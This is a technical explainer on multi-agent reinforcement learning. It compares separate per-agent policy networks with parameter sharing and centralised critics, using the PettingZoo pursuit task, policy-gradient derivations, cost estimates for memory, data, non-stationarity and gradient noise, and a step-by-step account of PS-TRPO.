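# One policy network per agent: why it scales badly, and what parameter sharing and centralised critics change

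## What are the options for training many agents at once?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Common examples are fleets of warehouse robots and groups of self-driving cars.

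Training a team of agents involves two choices that don't arise with a single agent. The first is whether every agent gets its own network or all of them run copies of one. The second is how much of what the whole team sees and does to use in training each agent. The two choices are easy to confuse, and the names of the algorithms add to the confusion.

### A grid with pursuers and evaders

*Pursuit*, a standard test task from the PettingZoo software library of multi-agent environments, illustrates the vocabulary. Eight pursuers hunt thirty evaders on a 16 by 16 grid with an obstacle in the middle. The evaders move at random, while each pursuer can go up, down, left or right, or stay put. A pursuer sees only the 7 by 7 block of cells centred on itself. When pursuers fully surround an evader, it disappears and each pursuer around it earns a reward of 5. An evader in open ground has four sides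 to block, so one pursuer can't catch it alone. Touching an evader earns 0.01. The game ends when no evaders remain or after 500 steps.

Each pursuer is an agent. Its observation at each step is three 7 by 7 layers (147 numbers) that mark walls, allies and opponents. The state is the full situation on the board, which no pursuer sees. All eight pursuers move in the same tick of the simulation, called an environment step, and the list of their moves is the joint action.

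The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the game, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses γ = 0.99 for its version of this task, so a catch ten steps away counts for about 4.5 instead of 5. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into a probability for each action, and the network that holds this rule is called the policy network, or actor.

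The usual formal model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In plain words: at every step each agent picks an action from what it alone has seen, the joint action moves the world to a new state, each agent receives a new private observation, and the team receives a single reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, and not on how the team got there. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines the model by nine items, which in slightly simplified notation are

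$$(I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ \{\Omega_i\},\ T,\ O,\ R,\ H,\ \gamma)$$

Here I is the set of agents, S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent *i*, and Ωᵢ is the set of things agent *i* can observe. The transition function T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into s′. O is the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to, and R(s, **a**) is the team's reward. H is the number of steps until the episode ends, and γ is the discount factor.

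A solution is a joint policy, one local policy per agent:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

where hᵢ is the history of agent *i*'s own observations and actions. The product is what makes the team decentralised, since no factor in it contains anybody else's history. History matters in pursuit because an evader that steps outside the 7 by 7 window still exists, and a policy that reads only the latest observation has already forgotten it. Such memoryless policies are popular anyway, though Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. For a memoryless policy, hᵢ in the formula shrinks to the current observation oᵢ.

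Pursuit with the scoring above does not quite fit the definition, because only the pursuers around the evader receive the reward of 5. Gupta and colleagues tried both a team-wide reward and a local one like this. They found that local rewards consistently improved convergence, but still judged the results by the team's total reward.

Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is infeasible at any interesting size. With a finite horizon the problem is NEXP-complete, which roughly means that the worst-case work grows as an exponential of an exponential. The fully observable single-agent problem can be solved in polynomial time. Practical methods instead improve a policy step by step, and most of those discussed here use the policy gradient.

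### The policy gradient

Take a single agent first. Let θ stand for the weights of its policy network and J(θ) for the return it can expect with those weights. The gradient of J is the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the expected return rises. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give the standard form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

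The first factor, ∇ log π, is the change in the weights that would make action *a* more likely in state *s*. The second, Q, scales that change by the return the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and follows its current policy afterwards. The expectation is an average over the states the agent visits under its current policy and the actions it picks there. The training program estimates this average from games the agent plays.

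Q is also unknown, and the crudest substitute is the return the agent got in that game, which is right on average but very noisy. The alternative is to train a second network, the critic, to estimate expected return. Methods that train both networks are called actor-critic methods.

Raw values of Q make a clumsy signal. Suppose a pursuer in some position can expect a return of 12, and that moving left is worth 13 and staying put 11. Both numbers are large and positive, so a sample of either action pushes its probability up, and the difference between them emerges only over many samples. The remedy is to subtract the value of the position itself, V(s). What remains is the advantage,

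$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

which is +1 for moving left and −1 for staying. V does not depend on the action, so the subtraction leaves the average gradient where it was and usually cuts the noise. In practice the critic often learns only V, and the quantity r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of this one, serves as an estimate of the advantage.

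Many multi-agent methods are named after two refinements, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). TRPO explicitly limits how far one update may move the policy, and PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the update.

The critic is used only to evaluate the actor's choices during training, and the actor picks actions without it afterwards. The critic can therefore take in information that the agent won't have after training, and most multi-agent methods that train a critic give it such information.

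### Why not one controller for the whole team?

The most direct way to handle ten agents is to treat them as one. A joint controller is a single policy that takes all the agents' observations as input and outputs all their actions, and any single-agent algorithm can train it.

Using one controller for all agents is attractive in principle. In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) note that it removes non-stationarity, the problem that each agent's environment keeps changing because its teammates are learning too. When all agents receive the same reward and the controller sees the full state, a single-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to find the optimum is also guaranteed to find it for the team.

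The problem is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five moves each, eight pursuers have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions, and ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A network with one output per joint action would need almost ten million outputs for the ten-pursuer game, which is still a toy problem. At 500 steps a game, trying each of those joint actions once, regardless of state, would take more than 19,500 games. Albrecht and colleagues consider three agents with six actions each, and remark that even 216 joint actions are more than most standard single-agent algorithms can easily handle.

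Gupta and colleagues avoid this half of the problem by factoring the output. The controller still receives all the observations, but it produces a separate set of action probabilities for each agent, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual ones. Ten pursuers then need 10 × 5 = 50 numbers instead of 9,765,625. The factored controller cannot randomly choose between sending two pursuers both left and both right, but this loss is small because it can still coordinate them through the observations it receives, and an optimal plan need not be random.

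Factoring does not reduce the input, however. The controller still needs all ten observations, 1,470 numbers in total, at every step, both during and after training. The input's length grows linearly with the number of agents, but the number of possible combinations of observations grows exponentially. According to Gupta and colleagues, this exponential growth ultimately makes centralised controllers impractical for complex tasks. In their 2017 pursuit experiments, the centralised controller did worse than policies that each read one agent's observation.

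The controller also has to receive every agent's observations. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which would have to send and receive the camera and sensor data of every vehicle around them in real time. If every agent could see the full state, each could run its own copy of the controller, compute the joint action and perform its own part, but a pursuer that sees only a 7 by 7 window lacks most of the input this requires.

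### Learning alone, and an early test of the alternatives

Fully independent learning is the other extreme. Each agent trains its own policy and a local critic that receives only that agent's observations and actions, and it treats its teammates as part of the environment. Ten pursuers need ten policy networks with five outputs each, and no network has to represent the joint action space. However, the full non-stationarity problem returns. A move that led to a catch earlier in training may fail later because another pursuer's policy has changed.

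Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent and cooperating learners on a task similar to the pursuit task. Hunters learned a table of action values while chasing randomly moving prey. In one experiment, two hunters used and updated the same policy, so it received two updates per step instead of one. They converged much faster than two independent hunters, but both pairs reached the same final performance.

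In a second experiment, two hunters had to capture each prey together. Independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey, which failed whenever they picked different ones. Hunters that could also sense their partner's position learned more slowly at first, because the number of situations to learn about grows exponentially with the number of agents, but they overtook the independent hunters and stayed well ahead. However, when the hunters could see only a short distance, sharing their sightings slowed training.

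These results anticipate much of the later debate, but Tan's hunters kept using the extra information while they hunted. In that respect, they were closer to a joint controller than to today's dominant methods.

### Central training, local action

Those methods follow centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which training may use all agents' information but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent *i* acts by a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), while its critic may be Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), a function of the full state and all agents' actions, or V(s), a function of the state alone. The same text calls CTDE the dominant approach to cooperative problems and describes it as "a design principle" rather than a single algorithm. CTDE suits any system that engineers can train in a simulator before they release it. PettingZoo's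 current version of pursuit supplies the whole 16 by 16 board for centralised training, alongside the pursuers' own windows.

As far as Amato knows, nobody has formally defined centralised training for decentralised execution. He traces it to research on planning, where one computer would work out a plan for several agents to carry out separately, and further back to work on team decisions in the 1950s. He includes anything available in training but not in use, even the weights of a common network. On this reading, a team can be "centralised" because its critic has access to all the information, or merely because its members share parameters, meaning that they use and jointly train one set of network weights. These choices have different drawbacks, and a team can make either without the other.

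| | Local critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate policies** | Fully independent learning | MADDPG |
| **Shared policy** | PS-TRPO; "independent PPO" as usually run | MAPPO as usually run |

In fully independent learning, agents share neither weights nor information. MADDPG, from Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent its own policy and critic, and each critic takes all agents' observations and actions as input. PS-TRPO, from Gupta and colleagues, trains one policy on every agent's experience and computes each agent's advantage from its own observation and action. MAPPO is PPO with a critic that takes in team-wide information. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) run it with one shared policy whenever the agents have identical observation and action spaces.

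The table excludes the joint controller because its agents cannot act on local observations. It also excludes methods such as QMIX, which pick actions from learned action values and have no separate actor.

Independent PPO (IPPO), in the lower left cell, has a misleading name. Its critic is local, but Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, share one set of actor weights and one set of critic weights across all the agents. They acknowledge that the algorithm uses centralised training in this one respect. Yu and colleagues set up their IPPO the same way, and Amato classes it as a CTDE method for this reason.

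Comparisons of MAPPO and IPPO therefore usually stay within the bottom row, because they vary the critic's input and keep parameter sharing fixed. When IPPO performs about as well as MAPPO, that is evidence that the wider critic added little on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether a separate network for every agent would have done as well. Yu and colleagues did use separate networks for the one benchmark task whose agents were not alike, which moves both algorithms up a row for that task.

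## Why does giving every agent its own policy network stop being practical?

Gupta and colleagues made the usual case against separate policies in 2017. They grant that agents with their own networks learn different roles more easily. But these agents don't share experience, so the team needs more of it, and each new agent adds another network to store and run. Gupta and colleagues also list non-stationarity as a drawback of separate policies.

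The argument is that separate policies become impractical as the number of agents grows, because of the networks, the data and the shifting environment. Lowe and colleagues added a fourth problem in the same year, noise in the policy gradient. Separate policies still did better than a joint controller at three, eight and sixteen agents, the team sizes in the three main tasks tested. Whether they become impractical at 20 agents or at 2,000 depends on how fast each problem grows.

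### The networks

An actor-critic method with separate policies needs 2N networks for N agents, because each agent has a critic as well as a policy (Kim and Sung, 2023, *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Memory therefore grows linearly with the number of agents.

The total number of parameters can still be small when it grows linearly with the number of agents. For example, a pursuit policy with 147 inputs, five outputs and the three hidden layers that Gupta and colleagues used (100, 50 and 25 units) has 21,255 parameters, so eight pursuers with separate networks have about 170,000 between them.

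Training takes more memory than the weights alone. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs 4 bytes for its value, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the most common optimiser. That makes 16 bytes. The largest team of small networks discussed here comes from Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, who wanted to train 200 agents. In a smaller experiment on the same kind of task, their networks had about 18,000 parameters. Two hundred policies of that size need

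$$200 \times 18{,}000 \times 16\ \text{bytes} = 57.6\ \text{MB}$$

Critics of the same size would double this to about 115 MB, which any laptop can hold.

The same sum looks very different for large networks. Ten policies of 8 billion parameters each need

$$10 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 16\ \text{bytes} = 1.28\ \text{TB}$$

When each agent's policy is a large language model, the number of separate networks is a serious constraint even for a small team. A single policy can take 128 GB of memory, so ten would fill 27 graphics cards with 48 GB each, before storing any of the intermediate results that training also needs.

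Sharing one network doesn't always keep the parameter count constant as agents are added. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) plots the count for teams of 4 to 1,024 agents. The count grows linearly both for separate policies and for a shared network with an agent indicator, because the indicator has one input per agent. But the shared network grows much more slowly. If its first hidden layer has 128 units, each new agent adds 128 weights, compared with 18,000 for a new separate policy.

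In some methods, the number of parameters grows faster than linearly with the number of agents. Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise MADDPG because its parameter count grows quadratically. This happens because MADDPG has one centralised critic per agent, and each critic's input layer widens as agents are added. With separate policies and local critics, the parameter count grows linearly.

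The effect on computation is harder to estimate than the effect on memory. Every agent has to pick an action at every step, so a team of N agents needs N forward passes per step, whether or not the agents share a network. Learning also takes about the same amount of arithmetic either way, if the team learns from each transition once. However, a shared network can process all N observations as one batch, with a single large matrix multiplication per layer, and the optimiser then updates one set of weights. Separate networks run one after another need N small multiplications per layer and N updates, each with a fixed overhead. How much time this overhead adds depends on the hardware and software.

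### The data

In T environment steps, a team of N agents produces N × T transitions. A shared policy network trains on all of them, while separate networks each train on only the T transitions from their own agent. To collect a batch of 24,000 transitions for each network, eight pursuers have to play 48 full-length games with separate policies, compared with six with a shared policy.

Christianos and colleagues give the example of robots learning to run a restaurant. It would be wasteful for each cook to learn independently how to chop ingredients. With separate networks, each cook has to do so, and if one happens to discover a good technique, the others don't benefit.

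Learning theory supports the same conclusion. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) bounds a team's error by the "effective dimension" of its policies, roughly the number of independent ways training can change them. The bounds add up the dimensions of separate policies but count shared parameters only once. Ten agents therefore contribute 10*d* if each has its own policy of dimension *d*, but only *d* if they share one. These are upper bounds on what a learner could need, so they don't show that real teams save that much.

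In practice the saving is usually smaller than N-fold, for two reasons. The first is that one agent's experience helps another only if both need the same skill. A waiter's experience, for example, is of little use to a cook.

The second reason is that agents in the same game have correlated experiences. Suppose the training program averages one gradient sample from each of N agents, and every pair of samples has correlation ρ. The average is then as precise as the average of

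$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. With ρ = 0, this equals N, the full gain. With ρ = 1, all agents report the same thing and it equals 1. Even a weak correlation matters in a large team: with ρ = 0.1, ten agents are worth 5.3 independent samples, and 200 agents are worth only 9.6. However many agents join, the number never passes 10. (Negative correlations could push it above N, but agents that share a reward and a game mostly share their luck.)

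*JaxMARL-BC* (2026) simulates economies of *n* households, whose combined behaviour sets the prices they all face. It runs E independent copies of the economy in parallel, and the policy network receives one batch of E × *n* transitions. One economy with 1,000 households and 100 economies with ten households each both give a batch of 1,000, but the first batch contains one price history and the second contains 100.

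An agent with its own network can also make up the shortfall by playing N times as many steps, which gives it N × T transitions from more varied games. The extra steps are a serious problem with physical robots or a slow simulator, but a minor one when simulation is fast.

In *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social-dilemma tasks for two to seven agents that runs on graphics processors, independent PPO learned at essentially the same rate with shared and separate parameters. The amount of data per update may explain this. One seven-agent task runs 256 copies of the game in parallel for 1,000 steps between updates, so each separate network receives 256,000 transitions per update. A shared network would receive seven times as many, but the extra data may add little.

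### Teammates that keep changing

A formula shows where non-stationarity comes from. Treating each agent's observation as determined by the state, for simplicity, the probability that agent *i* sees state *s* turn into *s′* after its own action is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} T(s, (a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}), s') \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j)$$

where **a**₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's actions. The rules of the game, T, never change. The policies πⱼ do, so Pᵢ changes with them. Gronauer and Diepold (2021), in *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning*, define non-stationarity in this way and call the result a "moving target problem".

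Suppose an evader sits still in a corner of the pursuit grid, with two open sides. Pursuers A and B each stand one step from a different open side. If both step in, they catch the evader and earn 5 each. Early in training, B steps in only 20% of the time, so stepping in is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 to A on average. Later, B steps in 90% of the time, and the same step is worth 4.5. A's position and choices haven't changed, but the estimate it learned early on is now far too low.

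This is especially harmful to methods with experience replay, which store past transitions in a buffer and train on random samples from it so that they can use each transition many times. An old transition stays accurate for a single agent in a fixed environment, but for pursuer A it records how the environment behaved when B was following an earlier policy. If the buffer holds equal numbers of early and late attempts, A learns that stepping in is worth 2.75, when the correct value is 4.5.

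Lowe and colleagues report keeping a million samples in their buffer and updating the networks after every 100 new ones. The oldest samples could therefore predate 10,000 updates to every agent.

There is no single growth rate for this cost, but a simple bound is possible. Suppose that since the program stored a transition, each teammate has changed so little that it would act differently at most 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would now act differently is then at most

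$$1 - 0.99^{\,N-1}$$

which is 9% for a team of ten and 86% for a team of 200. At first this grows almost linearly with the number of teammates. It is a worst case, since a pursuer at the far end of the grid can change its mind without affecting A at all.

Correcting old data is possible in principle. Lowe and colleagues mention earlier work that did this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to stored transitions that have become more likely under the current policies. In its basic form, the weight is a product of N − 1 ratios, one per teammate. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight is 2.4 for ten agents and about 170 million for 200, so a few transitions can outweigh all the others.

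TRPO and PPO avoid most of the staleness because they collect fresh data for each round of updates and then discard it, but they need more data as a result. Each agent's best response can also still change between batches, because its teammates' policies change. MADDPG's critics take every agent's actions as input, and given those inputs, the next state depends on the transition function T and not on how the teammates chose their actions.

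### Rewards that need the whole team

Lowe and colleagues illustrate the fourth cost with a very small game in which each of N agents picks 0 or 1 once. Agent *i* picks 1 with probability θᵢ, and training starts with θᵢ = 0.5 for every agent. The team earns a reward of 1 if all agents pick 1, and 0 otherwise.

The expected reward J is the probability that everybody picks 1, which gives the true gradient directly:

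$$J = \prod_i \theta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} \theta_j = 0.5^{\,N-1}$$

Every component is positive, so every agent should pick 1 more often. A learner doesn't know this formula, though, and has to estimate the gradient from play. Applied to one round of this game, the policy gradient gives the estimate

$$\hat{g}_i = R \left( \frac{a_i}{\theta_i} - \frac{1 - a_i}{1 - \theta_i} \right)$$

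where R is the reward and aᵢ the action. At θᵢ = 0.5 the bracket is +2 if the agent picked 1 and −2 if it picked 0. But R is zero unless everybody picked 1. So with probability 0.5ᴺ every component of the estimate is 2, and otherwise every component is 0. The average is 2 × 0.5ᴺ = 0.5ᴺ⁻¹, as it should be.

With ten agents, only one round in 1,024 gives any information about how to change the policies, and the other 1,023 leave them unchanged. With 20 agents, it is about one round in a million. Lowe and colleagues express this as the probability that a single-sample gradient estimate points in the right direction, meaning that its inner product with the true gradient is positive.

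Their main text gives a slightly different reward, which agents receive whenever all their actions are equal, including when all are 0. The proposition fails for that reward. With two or more agents at θᵢ = 0.5, the pulls towards 1 and 0 cancel, so the true gradient is zero and no estimate can have a positive inner product with it. The proof in the appendix uses the reward for all 1s instead, and the proposition holds for that reward. The proof also drops a factor of 2 from the gradient, but this doesn't affect the probability.

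The probability of a correct step is an unreliable measure of how easy learning is. If the program subtracts the average reward, 1/1,024, from R before computing the estimate, as the advantage does, failed rounds produce tiny steps in random directions. With ten agents, this raises the chance of a positive inner product from 0.1% to 38% but makes learning hardly any easier.

The ratio of signal to noise describes the difficulty better. With *p* = 0.5ᴺ, and without the subtraction, the mean of each component divided by its standard deviation is

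$$\frac{2p}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \approx 2^{-N/2}$$

For ten agents, the signal is about 1/32 of the noise, with or without the subtraction, so the program has to average about 1,000 rounds before the two are equal. For 20 agents, it needs about a million rounds. The variance itself falls as the team grows, as Lowe and colleagues note, because almost every estimate is zero, but the signal falls faster than the noise.

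Exponential growth makes this the worst of the four problems in theory, but the game is designed to be hard. The difficulty depends on how many agents have to succeed together, which can be far fewer than the whole team. Catching an evader in open ground takes four pursuers, whether the grid holds eight or 200. Partial rewards also help, such as the 0.01 that pursuers earn for touching an evader. The difficulty is greatest at the start. Once each of the ten agents picks 1 with probability 0.9, the team succeeds in 35% of rounds.

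Gupta and colleagues trained 200 pursuers on a 128 by 128 grid, where at least 16 had to meet in one cell to catch an evader. If 16 pursuers each had to guess which of two options was right, they would all guess correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average. The pursuers still learned the task, using one shared policy and a convolutional network that processed their surroundings as an image.

### Two hundred policies that were too slow to train

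Christianos and colleagues compared separate policies with their own method, which sorts the agents into groups and trains one network per group. They used a task called blind-particle spread, in which agents move around a plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent has to reach the landmark of its own colour, which it can't see.

With 30 agents in three or five groups, their method needed almost half the training time of 30 separate networks. They then used it to train four networks for 200 agents, in four groups of 50 that also differed in what they could observe. They write that training 200 separate networks was "infeasible" because of the high computational requirements.

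Memory can't be the explanation if the networks had anywhere near 18,000 parameters each, since 200 of those fit in 58 MB. The amount of arithmetic is unlikely to be the explanation either. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter to choose an action and another six to learn from the result once, so 200 agents need about 29 million operations per environment step. Tessera and colleagues ran smaller versions of the same task for 20 million steps, which would take 5.8 × 10¹⁴ operations with 200 agents. A graphics processor that does ten trillion operations a second would need about a minute at full speed, or two minutes with critics of the same size.

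The overhead of starting each operation is the more likely reason. Christianos and colleagues measured their times with a Python program on a server CPU. For networks with two layers of 64 or 128 units, starting an operation can take longer than running it, and separate networks multiply the number of operations.

In the 30-agent experiment by Christianos and colleagues, going from 30 networks to three or five halved the time per step. If that time consists of a fixed part plus an equal part for each network, the networks took up 55 to 60% of the original time. By this rough estimate, a step with 200 networks would take about four times as long as the original 30-network step, plus any extra time for the larger simulation. That would make it slow to run every method with several random seeds, but more computing power could make up for it. Christianos and colleagues give no running time for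 200 networks, so the real figure may have been much higher.

Chu and Ye found a similar gap in earlier tests on a graphics processor. They compared MADDPG, which gives each agent separate networks, with versions in which the agents share the actor, or both the actor and the critic. The table gives the training times, but Chu and Ye don't state the unit.

| | Two agents (food collection) | Six agents (legs of a walking robot) |
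|---|---|---|
| Separate actors and critics | 92,364 | 221,195 |
| Shared actor, separate critics | 80,693 | 130,538 |
| Shared actor and critic | 50,743 | 57,657 |

With six agents, full sharing was almost four times as fast, partly because it made fewer updates. In each iteration, MADDPG updated six actors and six critics, while the fully shared version picked one agent at random and updated each network once. The table therefore doesn't isolate the slowdown caused by separate parameters.

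Newer software reduces the overhead of running networks one by one. If N networks have the same shape, a program can stack their weights into one large array and run them all with a single batched operation. The networks still share no parameters. JAX, a library for numerical computing, has a function called vmap that turns code written for one instance into code for a batch of independent instances.

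*SocialJax* directly compares training times. Over a billion timesteps, independent PPO took almost as little time with separate parameters as with shared ones. Most of the penalty that Chu and Ye saw with six agents is therefore absent here, but the largest team had only seven. *SocialJax* also reports a simulator test with 20 agents that acted at random. With 4,096 parallel copies of one task, the simulator ran 780,000 steps a second, against 790,000 with the original seven agents. The simulation therefore scaled well, though this test trained no policies.

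Larger batches of separate networks have been trained in a different setting. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, trained 300 runs of one algorithm at the same time on a single graphics card, whose 48 GB of memory was the limiting factor. The estimated speed-up over the older PyTorch implementation was 95-fold, compared with fivefold for a single run. The 300 runs differed only in their random seeds and did not share a game, but the computation is close to training 300 separate policies, and each run also had its own simulations.

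In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) trained a single team of 1,000 agents for a million steps in 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Their agents shared one network, so the result is not direct evidence about separate networks. Tessera and colleagues compared the two approaches as the team grew, using an older graphics processor, and found that separate policies were slower and used more memory than a shared one. They timed only how long agents took to choose actions, and expect the gap to widen in real use, where separate networks also add updates and data transfers.

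None of these experiments trained 200 separate policies in one team, so they don't directly test whether it is infeasible. "Infeasible" looks right for the 2021 setup but wrong for small networks in general. A batched program on a current graphics processor should be able to train 200 small networks, using somewhat more resources than a shared network would. Batching doesn't help when each policy has billions of parameters, because the weights alone exceed the available memory.

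### Which of these costs sharing removes

| Cost | With separate policies | With one shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and memory | Grow linearly with N | Constant, apart from the agent indicator |
| Data per network in T steps | T transitions | N × T correlated transitions |
| Non-stationarity | Grows at most linearly at first | Remains |
| Gradient noise in the all-1s game | Signal-to-noise ratio falls as 2^(−N/2) | The same |

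Sharing does most for memory. It also reduces the data cost, by up to N-fold, if the agents need similar skills.

Teammates still change when agents share parameters. Every update to the shared network changes the behaviour of all N agents at once, so stored transitions still go stale. Gupta and colleagues compared methods on agents that shared parameters and found that one with experience replay did worse than PS-TRPO in pursuit. They suspected non-stationarity was the cause.

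Sharing parameters does not remove the noise in Lowe and colleagues' game either. If all agents share a single θ, the expected reward is θᴺ, so at θ = 0.5 the team still earns its reward in one round out of 2ᴺ. The true gradient and its estimate both become N times larger, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change.

Sharing can help with coordination in another way, however. Tessera and colleagues trained teams in a game that rewards identical actions, using a plain policy gradient without a critic. Each agent could see what everyone had done in the previous round. After 10,000 training steps, pairs with separate policies reached an average reward of 0.83, teams of four 0.32, teams of eight 0.14 and teams of sixteen 0.07. With one shared policy and no agent indicator, the reward was 1.00 at every size. Separate policies can come to favour different actions and then have to converge on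 a common one, while copies of one network that receive the same input always favour the same action. In a companion game that rewards distinct actions, separate policies do better for this reason.

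## How can one policy network control many different agents?

With full parameter sharing, all N agents use the same weights θ. Agent *i* picks action aᵢ with probability π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is its own observation. Training has to combine the experience of all N agents into a single update to θ.

### Adding up the agents' gradients

The rule for that change follows from the product form of the joint policy. Suppose first that every agent has its own weights θᵢ. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

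$$\log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \sum_{i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Only one term in this sum contains θᵢ. As *Zero Collapse* (2026) spells out, the other terms vanish when we differentiate with respect to agent *i*'s weights, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(s, \mathbf{a})\; \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i) \right]$$

Here Q is the team's expected return after the joint action **a**. An agent can estimate this gradient from its own observations, its own actions and the team's reward. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that agents each following their own gradient in this way make exactly the same updates as one learner following the gradient of the whole factored policy.

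Now require all the weights to be equal, θ₁ = … = θ_N = θ. A small change to θ then changes every agent's policy at once, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} J \,\Big|_{\theta_i = \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i) \right]$$

We can check this with the game in which a team earns 1 only if every agent picks 1. With two agents, J = θ₁θ₂, so the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are θ₂ and θ₁. If both agents use the same θ, these add up to 2θ, which is the derivative of θ².

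*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) also states that, with weight sharing, the global gradient equals the sum of the individual agents' gradients. This sum is the exact gradient of the team's expected return under the constraint that all agents have equal weights. Some methods average over the agents instead, as Yu and colleagues do in MAPPO. This divides the gradient by N, which changes its length but not its direction.

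The result depends on Q being the return of the whole team. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives a common form of the shared gradient in which each agent's term contains that agent's own return. The two versions agree if all agents receive the same reward. If rewards are local, the sum of these terms leaves out the effect of each agent's actions on its teammates' rewards. *Breaking the mold* (2024) derives the gradient for two agents that each have their own value, and each agent's value multiplies both agents' terms.

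In the pursuit task with local rewards, a pursuer that drives an evader towards four teammates and then leaves gets no reward for the catch. The full gradient would still reinforce that behaviour, unlike the version with local returns. But local returns are less noisy, which may be why Gupta and colleagues found that they improved convergence.

### PS-TRPO step by step

PS-TRPO shows how a training program uses the shared gradient. Each round has five steps.

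1. **Collect.** All agents act with the current weights θₖ. The program records each agent's observations, index *m*, actions and rewards.
2. **Pool.** The program puts every agent's trajectory into one batch of up to 24,000 time steps.
3. **Compute advantages.** The program subtracts a predicted value from the discounted return that followed each transition. Gupta and colleagues predict this value with a linear function, so their critic is much simpler than their policy.
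4. **Update once.** The program looks for new weights that make actions with positive advantages more likely, but limits how far the policy may move.
5. **Copy back.** Every agent receives the new weights, and the program discards the batch and starts again.

In the fourth step, the program maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o, m)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid o, m)}\; A(o, m, a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\pi_{\theta_k} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.01$$

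The fraction is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. If a pursuer moved left with probability 0.20 and the new weights raise that to 0.25, the fraction is 1.25, and the action's advantage is multiplied by 1.25. At the old weights, the gradient of L is ∇ log π times the advantage, averaged over all the agents' transitions, so the first small step follows the shared gradient.

The constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A pursuer that picks each of its five moves 20% of the time could raise one of them to about 26% before reaching the limit of 0.01. The limit applies to the average over all observations in the batch, so the policy can change more in some situations than in others.

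This limit allows the team's joint policy to change more than each agent's policy. When agents choose independently, the divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences. If a round produces a divergence of 0.01 per agent, the joint divergence is 0.08 with eight pursuers and 2 with 200. The team's combined behaviour may therefore be very different in the next round, even though each pursuer has changed only a little.

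Parameter sharing also works with other algorithms. MAPPO pools the agents' data in the same way but replaces the explicit constraint with PPO's clipping. Chu and Ye applied sharing to MADDPG and expected it to make learning nearly N times faster and the training samples more diverse.

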